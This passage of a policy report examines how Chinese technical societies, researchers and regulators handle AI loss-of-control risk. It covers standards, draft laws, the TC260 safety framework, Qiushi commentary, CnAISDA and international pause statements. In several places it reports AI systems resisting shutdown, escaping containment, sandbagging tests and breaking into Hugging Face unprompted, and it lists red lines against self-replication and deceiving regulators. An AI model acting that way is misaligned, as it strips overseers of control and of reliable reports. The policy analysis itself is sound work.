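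CCF's distinguished members need at least 15 years in the profession and an outstanding record in one of six areas: engineering projects, publications or patents, education, management, services, or work for CCF. Good safety research would count as publications. But a manager who delayed a product because it seemed dangerous would get no credit for the delay, and might look less successful than a rival who launched on time. CCF could correct this by adding a seventh area, or by letting its selection committee reject candidates with a record of recklessness. But the committee's senior members could use a vague test of responsibility to keep out critics and competitors.

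The China Computer Federation (CCF) also influences what researchers discuss. Its annual China National Computer Congress attracts more than 10,000 people, so a session there on loss of control would reach far more engineers than a specialist workshop. But under its rules on hosting and joining events, *CCF 关于主办和参与活动的规定* (2020), CCF bears political as well as legal and financial responsibility for any event it hosts. Its branches can't host events themselves. Anyone who wanted CCF to host a debate on halting AI development would therefore have to persuade its leadership to accept that responsibility. CCF can instead "support" an event, which means it lends its name but doesn't help organise the event or take responsibility for it.

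Technical standards may be CCF's most practical tool. Its 2022 rules let it publish them for its member companies and anyone else who wants to adopt them. The standards must be consistent with national and industry standards but may be stricter. CCF prioritizes subjects that no official standard covers yet, so it doesn't have to wait for the state. For example, it could specify how developers should isolate an AI agent during training, which would address the escapes and attempted escapes that Chinese companies reported in 2026. Engineers would find this easier to follow than a principle about controllability, because they could check whether they had done it.

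Such a standard is weak because companies can ignore it. They may also help write it, since corporate members above a certain tier can apply to join CCF's standards committee, alongside senior individual members. Companies are useful drafters because they know how their systems fail, but they would rather not write a standard that their own products can't meet. A voluntary standard has more force when a powerful institution relies on it, such as a hospital that buys only from companies that comply.

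### The boycott of an IEEE division

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts business with the companies it names. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international technical association registered in New York, responded by barring Huawei's staff from editing or reviewing papers. On 30 May CCF announced that it would "temporarily suspend communications and cooperation" with IEEE's Communications Society (ComSoc) (Zhao 2019, *China's leading computer science research group tells members to stay away*).

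CCF asked its members to stop contributing to ComSoc's events and publications and to stop reviewing its papers, according to Euronews' *Chinese computer research body to cut ties with division of US-based IEEE* (2019). Meng said in the South China Morning Post that CCF would also delete some IEEE journals from its list. Removing a journal affects more people than appealing to members, because it lowers the value of publishing there for anyone whose employer uses the list.

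CAAI joined the protest as one of ten Chinese organisations that issued a joint statement opposing the "politicization of academic communication", China Daily reported. Zhang Haixia of Peking University and Liu Yiqun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, publicly resigned from IEEE editorial boards, according to Yicai Global's *Leading Chinese Scholars Quit IEEE Board Amid Huawei Review Ban*.

CCF accused ComSoc of violating the "open, equal and non-politicized nature" of an academic organisation. The complaint was awkward coming from a society whose present charter accepts the Party's leadership, but it was reasonable to object to excluding reviewers because of their employer. CCF suspended relations only with ComSoc, a division of IEEE, and not with IEEE as a whole, with which it had jointly given awards to young computer scientists since 2016.

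IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, after the US Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to publishing, so it is hard to tell whether the boycott influenced the decision. The episode shows that Chinese societies can organise a collective refusal within days and some prominent scholars will give up positions for a cause.

A refusal over AI safety would be much harder to organise. In 2019 the demand was simple, and anyone could see whether IEEE had met it. CCF's members largely had to stop doing unpaid work for a foreign organisation, and their government was in dispute with Washington over Huawei. If CCF asked members not to review papers on recursive self-improvement, they would disagree about which papers qualified, and many would be refusing to help their own field. They would also be slowing research that the state wants to speed up. A narrower refusal might work better,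 such as declining to review any paper about a dangerous capability unless it described safeguards.

### CAA and autonomous machines

CAA has the most direct professional interest in machines that act by themselves, because automation engineers design the systems that steer vehicles and run factories. IEEE shows what such a society can do. Daly and colleagues describe how its initiative on autonomous and intelligent systems gathered hundreds of participants from six continents, who agreed on five general principles for ethical design. IEEE then set up working groups to develop technical standards from the discussions. Developing standards takes longer than publishing a page of principles, but it produces details that engineers can test.

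CAA's description of itself mentions no comparable programme. It lists awards for Party building, for its journals and for fighting poverty, and a "National Advanced Social Organization" title from the Ministry of Civil Affairs in 2021. Any society would fill such a page with its proudest moments, so the fact that it omits safety does not show that all 63 technical committees neglect the subject. The honours do indicate what CAA's supervisors have rewarded. If CAST created an award for the society that did most to make autonomous systems safe, CAA and its sister societies would have a reason to compete on safety.

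### What the four can enforce

| Body | What it controls | How it has used its position |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Its own research and staff, "BAAI scholar" titles | Released the Beijing AI Principles and gathered endorsements |
| CCF | Membership, titles, events, standards and a recommended list | Suspended ties with ComSoc and asked members to boycott it |
| CAAI | Titles, an annual congress and a conference list | Appointed an ethics committee and joined the protest against IEEE |
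| CAA | Titles and technical committees | Helped to recruit experts for the 2021 survey |

CCF has the strongest formal powers, but losing its membership would hurt some people much more than others. A professor who hopes to become a fellow, or whose university counts papers by CCF's list, has reason to stay on good terms with it. An engineer at DeepSeek or Zhipu can train a leading model without any society's approval, and a company's investors care more about its products than about its staff's titles. The societies therefore have the least influence over the people whose decisions matter most for the safety of frontier AI. BAAI can directly control the development of its own models, but not of anyone else's.

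Even among members, CCF's written penalties are poorly suited to enforcing norms. Its charter provides for expulsion after a serious violation and treats members as having resigned if their fees are three months late, but it sets out no milder penalty, such as a fine or a temporary loss of a title. A council whose only penalty is expulsion will usually do nothing, particularly if the accused is eminent. The charter also has no procedure for investigating a complaint about a member's research and no protection for an employee who reports a dangerous project.

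Funding is also a difficulty, because evaluating a leading model requires specialists and a great deal of computing power. CCF lists membership fees, donations, services and government grants as its permitted sources of income, but says it takes no government funding. It could ask large companies to pay for inspections of their own models, but that would damage its credibility. A government grant would create a different conflict of interest, because the state would be both funding and supervising the inspector. BAAI is better placed to evaluate models because it has trained large ones and has the engineers to test them.

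The documents that these four bodies have published about themselves contain no new rule on AGI or loss of control for 2025 or 2026. One of the more than 100 technical committees in CCF and CAA may have adopted a rule that attracted little notice, but it would have little effect, because a professional norm works only if people in the profession have heard of it. Huang's 2025 call for stronger shields was his own opinion and did not commit BAAI to anything.

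CAST was active on AI ethics in this period, but it worked with other partners. Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) reports that a member of CAST's Party leadership group spoke at the opening of a national forum on ethics in the age of AI on 21 November 2025. The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which was still being set up, organised the forum. The co-hosts were CAST's academy for innovation strategy, Fudan's philosophy school, and an ethics institute that CAST shares with Fudan.

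A separate ethics society could criticise AI developers more freely than CAAI, whose members include the developers. But it would not award computing fellowships or rank AI conferences, so it would still need CCF or CAAI to give its recommendations any force among researchers.

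## How researchers' proposals become state rules

Only the state can stop a company from releasing an AI model, so researchers who want binding rules on general AI have to persuade ministries, regulators or Party leaders. They lecture to leaders, sit on expert committees, help to draft standards, review projects for ethical problems and write model laws. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China. It adds that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones.

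Ideas also pass from the state to researchers. A professor may bring an idea to a ministry one year and explain the ministry's ideas to the public the next, so it is often hard to tell whether an expert brought about a rule or only agreed with it.

### Lectures to leaders

In autumn 2018 Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called human-level intelligence in every respect the field's "grand ultimate goal". He thought it was far off, because existing systems were good at perception but very weak at abstraction and reasoning. Four years later he told fellow scientists that a machine with such intelligence was neither possible nor necessary.

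Tan described an "angel camp" that expects AI to transform industry and medicine, and a "devil camp" that considers it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also told the legislators about a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions on malicious uses of AI. He listed possible social problems, beginning with "loss of control over security", followed by legal and moral confusion, lost privacy and an investment bubble. "Loss of control" here seems to mean that security problems become unmanageable, not that people lose control of an AI system.

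His lessons from the history of AI included supporting basic research, tolerating failure and setting realistic targets. They are sensible, and a research administrator also stands to benefit from all of them. Legislators who believed him had little reason to hurry with a law on general AI.

They heard another lecture on AI in 2024. *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy* (Cowhig, 2026) gives the lecture's title in a list of translations. The title includes the word "legislation", so lawmaking had evidently become part of the briefing by then.

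Scientists have lectured at both of the Politburo's study sessions on AI, Gao Wen in October 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025. Official accounts describe Xi's remarks at length but barely describe the lectures, so outsiders can't compare the scientists' advice with what Xi said. The leaders choose the subject and the speaker, so an invitation shows that they wanted to hear about AI, but not whether they accepted the advice.

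Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts behind CnAISDA influenced a speech Xi gave in the months before their paper, most likely the one at the April 2025 session. That is possible, since the association had started work two months earlier and its leaders are well connected. But Zheng, who has argued since at least 2017 for keeping people in the loop, lectured at the same session, so any expert advice that shaped the speech could have come from him or from the experts behind CnAISDA.

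### Expert committees and ethics reviews

Members of an expert committee can do more than lecturers, because they write text that a ministry may publish. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan. That June the committee issued eight principles for "responsible AI", which called for AI to be safe and controllable and for continued study of the potential risks of more advanced systems. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, led the drafting of another set of principles that year. According to Singer and colleagues, these also called for safe and controllable AI.

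In 2021 Xue's committee went further and asked that AI always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used similar wording two years later. Singer and colleagues consider the committee's request the first significant appearance of catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy.

This sequence is the best evidence that researchers influenced the state's position on loss of control. The committee was working for a ministry, and Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But the Party was already asking for "secure, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, so the committee and Xi's speechwriters may have separately adapted that older wording. The ministry also had to accept the norms before it published them. An early draft of the 2023 initiative without the phrase, or an official's recollection of where it came from, would be much stronger evidence that the committee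 was the source of the later wording.

Some expert writing follows the leadership instead. At the Shanghai conference, Xi asked a series of questions, including how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. In August the Party journal *Qunzhong* ran *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (roughly, "Answering the questions of the age on AI development"), in which scholars answered his questions one at a time. Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, wrote that AI had already surpassed people in logical thinking. He thought that relations with it would be complicated and dangerous until people learned to treat one another humanely. Tang did more than praise Xi, but he was answering Xi's question, so the essay can't be evidence that he influenced Xi.

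The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms were ethical guidance, and a developer who ignored them broke no law. The ethics review rules that took effect in December 2023 have more force. They require universities, institutes and companies whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions to set up a review committee. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety, and algorithms able to mobilise public opinion.

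A laboratory training a general model could argue that its project fits neither category, because it doesn't yet know how customers will use the model. The institution also appoints the committee that does the first review. The rules therefore suit a robot surgeon better than a model that might learn to improve itself.

### Two draft AI laws

Two groups of legal scholars have written complete drafts of an AI law and published them for the state to use. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues from several institutions published another draft in March 2024.

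Zhou's team proposed a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. A developer would need a licence for anything on the list, and would only have to register the rest. Zhang's group proposed extra duties for developers of "critical AI", who would have to set up a safety department, assess risks regularly and report incidents. Critical AI includes foundation models, the large general models that companies build products on, once they pass a certain level of computing power, size or use.

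Zhou's list would let officials block a product before it appeared, but only if they had already recognised the danger and listed it. Under Zhang's draft, a very large model would automatically face the extra duties, even if nobody had thought of a dangerous use for it, but the developer could go ahead while carrying them out. Someone who feared loss of control would want to combine the two by requiring a licence for any model above a certain size. Zhang's group left regulators to set the size threshold, which would probably be the most contested number in the law.

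Neither draft has become law. The State Council included an AI bill in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. He was not promising a bill, since research comes before drafting.

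The drafts could still influence a future law or a narrower regulation, since officials can borrow a definition without crediting anyone. But not all legal scholars want a comprehensive law soon. The June 2026 essay in *Twenty-First Century* opposed early, strict rules for every kind of AI, and officials who prefer to wait can cite it.

### Loss of control in three editions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework has gone further than any draft law in describing loss of control. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a new edition each September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

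| Edition | How the drafters describe the danger | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nobody can rule out that future AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | First explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework |
| 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first and leads to the rest | A governance principle of preventing loss of control |
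| 2026 | AI already shows a trend towards recursive self-improvement | Disobedience and deception as risks of the models themselves |

In the 2024 edition the drafters raised the possibility of AI "competing with humans for control", as The Straits Times paraphrased it. In 2025 they wrote that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", as translated in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). By 2026 they were describing a trend they thought had already begun. MIRI quotes them as asking whether AI's development "may exceed human anticipation and control". They also discussed industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown, escaped containment, or deliberately did badly on tests to hide their abilities.

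The third edition probably came out on Monday, 14 September 2026. Mint says it came out on the Monday after the state security minister's article of 13 September, and MIRI also dates it to September.

The 2026 wording resembles the 2021 warning by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues about recursive self-improvement, and officials could easily have learned of it through the Chinese Academy of Engineering. But by September 2026 the drafters also had much newer material, including the Hugging Face attack and Chinese companies' reports about their own agents. The drafters cite industry reports, so this newer material is at least as likely a source as the 2021 paper.

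These passages are not attributed to individual scientists. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of the 2025 edition and involved research institutes and companies. A researcher, an engineer or an official could have suggested the sentence about leaps in intelligence.

A later commentary on the regulator's website is more explicit than the 2025 edition itself. In it, an expert explained that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and wrote of AI "breaking loose". The regulator was evidently comfortable with that reading, since it published the commentary. But the expert was interpreting an existing principle, so the commentary would be evidence of influence only if the expert had also helped to draft the principle.

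The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty under it, even if its models are getting better at deception. The 2026 drafters wrote that the speed and direction of AI's development demand "attention and vigilance", which is too vague for an inspector to judge whether a company has complied.

A TC260 document becomes much more powerful when the regulator requires companies to meet it before launching a product. The regulator has done this with the generative AI standard, and a model must pass the standard's test questions before the public can use it. Researchers and companies that help draft such a standard can therefore affect every laboratory in the country. But the tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found that China's leaders had not yet imposed binding safety requirements for frontier models.

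In May 2026 the regulator and other authorities jointly issued guidelines on AI agents that came closer to researchers' proposals. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The risks they list include "operational loss of control", poisoned data and manipulated algorithms.

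The word "operational" suggests a smaller problem than the one in the framework. An agent that deletes the wrong files is operationally out of control, but a company can restore the files from a backup. The same precautions would help a little against a more dangerous system, since engineers have to notice bad behaviour before they can stop it. But developers can easily satisfy a duty to improve, and the guidelines as reported set no level of danger at which they must stop.

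### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

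The journal's term was *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst". An explosion implies that AI improves itself faster and faster, while a burst could be any period of rapid progress. Human survival is in danger on either reading, so the looser translation mainly changes the explanation of why.

Jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion, and that it contains no call to slow down. Readers who see it as a policy signal can reply that a journal so close to the leadership would be unlikely to print such a sentence casually. The article also fits the framework TC260 issued two months earlier. But it appeared three days before Xi met President Trump, so the editors may partly have had foreign readers in mind.

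Earlier articles in the Party's theory press show how much its writers differ. In June, *Red Flag Manuscript*, which *Qiushi*'s website also carries, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), with contributions from three invited scholars. One of them, Yang Jianlei, called AI a tool of production without consciousness. He thought panic about machines replacing people came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement.

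On 19 July a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website discussed how AI could run "both fast and steadily", a phrase from Xi's speech in Shanghai two days earlier. He named the risks of biased algorithms, people seeing only information that suits them, and misuse of data. He wrote that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability.

Five days later the same website carried a very different piece by Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control entirely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines.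 Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real, but that the answer was to speed up governance and never refuse to develop AI.

The accident at an American company is the most likely reason for the change within five days, since Zhong's whole article is about it, though the two writers may simply have had different interests. Scientists had been making the same argument for years, and the accident made it suitable for the Party's leading theory website. The warning also served a political purpose, since Zhong used the accident to criticise the United States for leaving AI to the market.

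The November article would be difficult to trace to a particular researcher. Jacquesthibs attributes the warning to the journal, and *Qiushi* sometimes publishes commentaries under pen names. For instance, a July commentary on keeping technology as a tool for people carries the pen name Wen Ping. An idea from Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao could reach print this way without anyone outside the editorial office knowing its source.

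The official press did not prepare its readers for a slowdown afterwards. On 26 November, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) presented AI as a new engine of growth, with driverless trucks in mines and robotic arms in factories. Around the same time, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* in Global Times, a Party newspaper, attacked a New York Times opinion piece of 23 November that predicted a Chinese panic about AI and a clampdown on Chinese companies. The Global Times article compared the prediction to fiction and said China's AI grew from policy guidance and support for innovation.

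The two articles count against the idea that the leadership had decided on a clampdown and was using *Qiushi* to announce it. They don't contradict the *Qiushi* article, because a government can promote AI in factories while fearing an intelligence explosion. A new requirement to test models for dangerous abilities would be a clearer signal than another article, but ministries would need more than two weeks to write it.

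### Researchers, the security services and industry

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published his own account of AI's dangers on 13 September, a day before the new framework appeared. His essay was in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages, so the same regulator put out two quite different ideas of AI risk within two days.

Chen worried mainly about what enemies would do with AI. According to NDTV Profit, he feared that "hostile forces" would use faked videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide society, and that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state secrets and personal data. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might monopolise technical standards and restrict exports in the name of national security. The Straits Times reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's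 critical infrastructure.

Most of these dangers would exist even if every AI system obeyed its operators perfectly. Countering them requires censorship, counter-intelligence and better cyber defence. They also give the state a reason to build stronger AI. According to Mint, Chen described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. A researcher who fears that a Chinese laboratory will lose control of its model needs the state to restrain that laboratory, but Chen's argument gives the state little reason to do so.

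Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank tied to the security services, made a similar case in late November on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wanted faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology because technology was developing faster than institutions. He agreed with the professors who drafted AI laws on this, but his examples were faked content, manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms, which he feared would weaken social trust and interfere with the state's decisions. He also proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats and combine data from many state bodies. Such legislation would probably increase the state's power over information more than its power over the training of frontier models.

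Both the scientists and the security officials worry about cyberattacks. Chen said that AI is getting better at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for the same abilities. If Beijing ever requires every developer to test for dangerous abilities before release, it may well start with hacking, because a powerful ministry already wants that danger under control, while tests for deception would have fewer supporters.

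Economic officials push policy towards faster use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council announced the "AI Plus" initiative. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* ("Communists and AI", 2026). Officials can measure adoption and may be promoted for raising it. Nobody has a comparable target for keeping AI under human control, and a local official who delayed a project for safety reasons would be further from the adoption target.

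Vedomosti also reports that Chen Deli of DeepSeek warned in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years. He wanted AI companies to tell the public which occupations would go first. His proposal would be a small burden compared with a pause, but it conflicts with the state's cheerful presentation of AI Plus.

Concern for economic growth has changed at least one AI regulation. Singer and colleagues write that the 2023 draft rules on generative AI were more restrictive than the final version, in which the regulators called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*. The researchers connect the change to the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the pandemic lockdowns. CnAISDA, which represents China on AI safety abroad, also includes a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The centre has little background in AI, and Singer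 and colleagues suggest that it may be there to balance the members who care most about safety.

Officials can interpret the same broad Party safety goal differently. Singer and colleagues compared two explanations of the leadership's July 2024 decision to set up an AI safety supervision system. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In People's Daily, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Xue or Yao could plausibly have influenced the Jiangsu official's interpretation, but the official may have reached it without them.

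Publishing a proposal in a prominent official outlet doesn't guarantee that it will become a rule. In a January dialogue in People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, Zeng Yi said that the present method of teaching models through human feedback would probably fail with superintelligence. He hoped that a superintelligence could develop its own moral intuition and empathy, and called for an international body with the power to act. He also said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush, but no rule for a slower pace followed.

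The state has adopted researchers' descriptions of the danger more readily than their more restrictive remedies. Officials can write that AI must remain under human control without delaying any products, but licensing very large models, or pausing their development until someone knew how to control them, would hold up companies that the State Council wants to grow.

However, a researcher can warn about the risks of AI and still share the ministries' ambition to develop it. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, helped write the 2021 paper on the risks of AGI. After American executives called for slower development in September 2026, he told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that fears alone did not justify restrictions. The Russian news site SIA reported his remarks in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*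 ("Chinese experts see no need to slow AI development").

As one exception, Gao would restrict systems that might go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals. This is narrower than a general slowdown, but it covers the systems his 2021 paper described as most dangerous. If regulators made this restriction binding, they would have to decide whether it applied to Zhipu's two-year project to build self-improving AI.

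## International statements and the dispute over slowing down

Chinese regulators can restrain only Chinese laboratories, so scientists who fear losing control of AI also need foreign governments and companies to act. Since 2023, several of China's best-known researchers have signed international statements calling for such action. In September 2026, the heads of leading American laboratories called for slower development, and the Chinese government reacted with hostility. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI safety in Shenzhen.

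### What Chinese researchers have signed

| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A public and verifiable halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
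| The same dialogues, Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| The same dialogues, Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| The same dialogues, Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety before deployment, red lines that outsiders can verify, and investment in safer designs |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |

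Zeng Yi signed the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, according to MIRI. Huang Tiejun also signed the pause letter, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua signed the Statement on AI Risk. Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Singer and colleagues report that Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements from these meetings. Press reports in October 2025 listed Yao and Zhang Yaqin as signatories of the superintelligence statement.

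These statements call for major action by governments and laboratories but commit their signatories to very little. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, which does not forbid training larger models, and went on training them. Those who signed the pause letter took a stronger position, because it specified which activity should stop and for how long.

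The superintelligence statement goes furthest. The 2023 pause could have ended after six months, but this ban would last until both conditions were met, which might never happen. Yao's signature is notable because he helps lead CnAISDA and the Party's idea of orderly development includes no limit on capability. He can still support human-level AI without contradicting himself, since the ban covers only superintelligence. Respondents to the 2021 survey had no way to express that combination of views.

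The Beijing statement of March 2024 is the most specific about what AI systems must not do. Under its red lines, no system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
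- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed this statement two years before his company announced a project to build self-improving AI. The project doesn't necessarily break the first red line, which allows self-improvement with human approval. But approval protects nobody if the engineers can't understand the changes.

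The red line on cyberattacks is easier to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, so the only question is whether the harm was serious enough to count as a breach. The rule against misleading regulators matters most, because nobody can enforce the other rules on a system that hides what it can do. The Beijing statement did not create a body to investigate suspected breaches.

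### How China got its counterpart to an AI safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, the idea of a Chinese institute emerged publicly at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September, Zeng presented a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

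The resulting body was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between the rivals. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research centres under the industry ministry.

CnAISDA dates from February 2025, when it made its public debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying wrote about its launch in the South China Morning Post on 12 February. MIRI says the association was founded in June 2025. This is probably a mistake, since June is when Singer and colleagues' paper came out, and MIRI relies on that paper for information on the association's leadership.

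Yao, Xue and Zeng are among CnAISDA's leaders. Fu Ying has been its most prominent public advocate, although its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues wrote. CnAISDA has a Tsinghua phone number and address.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign governments and safety institutes, and it also advises the Chinese government. At its launch, it presented a six-point proposal that calls for scientific consensus on red lines and a global ability to curb the spread of dangerous models. The English text also includes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text includes only early warning. The English version is more demanding because a threshold would require someone to decide in advance what level of danger is too high.

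The aim of curbing dangerous models is also hard to reconcile with Fu's article. She defended open-source models because outsiders can find their faults more easily, but nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released.

Singer and colleagues identify several limits to CnAISDA. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members did, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its website was only in English, and Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. BAAI is also on the US Entity List, which could discourage American institutions from working with it.

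Paul Triolo was more impressed a year later. In Graylin and colleagues' report on the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, he argues that looking for one Chinese safety institute may have been a mistake. He says Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's group in Beijing work out which risks to test for. This makes CnAISDA's lack of staff less important, but its members' lack of power still matters. A foreign government that reached a testing agreement with CnAISDA would still need a Chinese ministry to make DeepSeek or Alibaba comply.

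### The September 2026 proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. China's foreign ministry and state media rejected the proposal as fearmongering and an attempt to contain China.

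Some Chinese officials had earlier called for restraint themselves. MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the Davos forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both men wanted governments to negotiate rules, preferably at the United Nations. Amodei's proposal came from an American company, and he had publicly argued for tight controls on chip exports to China, so a Chinese official could sincerely want restraint and still distrust his proposal.

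The researchers do not all agree with the ministry. Gao Wen came closest to its position, despite his exception for systems that might change their own goals, and Eric Xu of Huawei wanted Chinese developers to go faster. Zeng had said in January that he would rather slow down a little, but Amodei's essay had not yet appeared, so he was not endorsing an American plan.

Others have called for cooperation but not a slowdown. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to address existential risks. A year later, Xue Lan told the panel with Bernie Sanders that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were too fragmented. This position is much easier to hold in China than Zeng's because the government also calls for cooperation. It does not settle what a researcher would want if cooperation required Chinese laboratories to delay a model.

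### Who would gain from a pause

Some pauses favour whoever leads, which is a common objection to pausing, but others help those who are behind. Suppose an American laboratory's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a Chinese laboratory's scores 80. If both stop all training, the gap stays at 20, but if they stop only at 100, the Chinese laboratory can catch up. The 2023 letter proposed the second kind of pause, with GPT-4 as the limit, when Chinese developers were still behind GPT-4. The pause would therefore have helped them, at least for six months.

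Slowing every laboratory by the same proportion would lengthen the leader's lead in time. At half speed, a laboratory that is a year behind would need two years to reach the leader's present position. During a halt to training, the leader could still build data centres, and the side with more chips could then resume with a larger advantage. Chinese researchers therefore have good reason to ask what would happen to chips and data centres before they support a pause.

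Trump raised the opposite objection to the Chinese one. After the September summit in Washington, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, without making clear who "they" were. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more.

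The US president fears that slowing down would make the United States lose its lead, while Chinese state media fear that it would preserve that lead. They may be picturing different kinds of pause. A limit set at an agreed level of danger would let China catch up, and the United States would have to accept losing its lead. If development were frozen at present levels, China would have to accept staying behind. Any serious proposal has to choose between these limits or compensate one side for its loss.

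### Export controls and trust

Many Chinese practitioners doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The people Graylin spoke to at the Shanghai conference were willing to cooperate but did not expect it to honour its promises. He heard more complaints about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs, and the most frequent request was to take companies off the blacklists.

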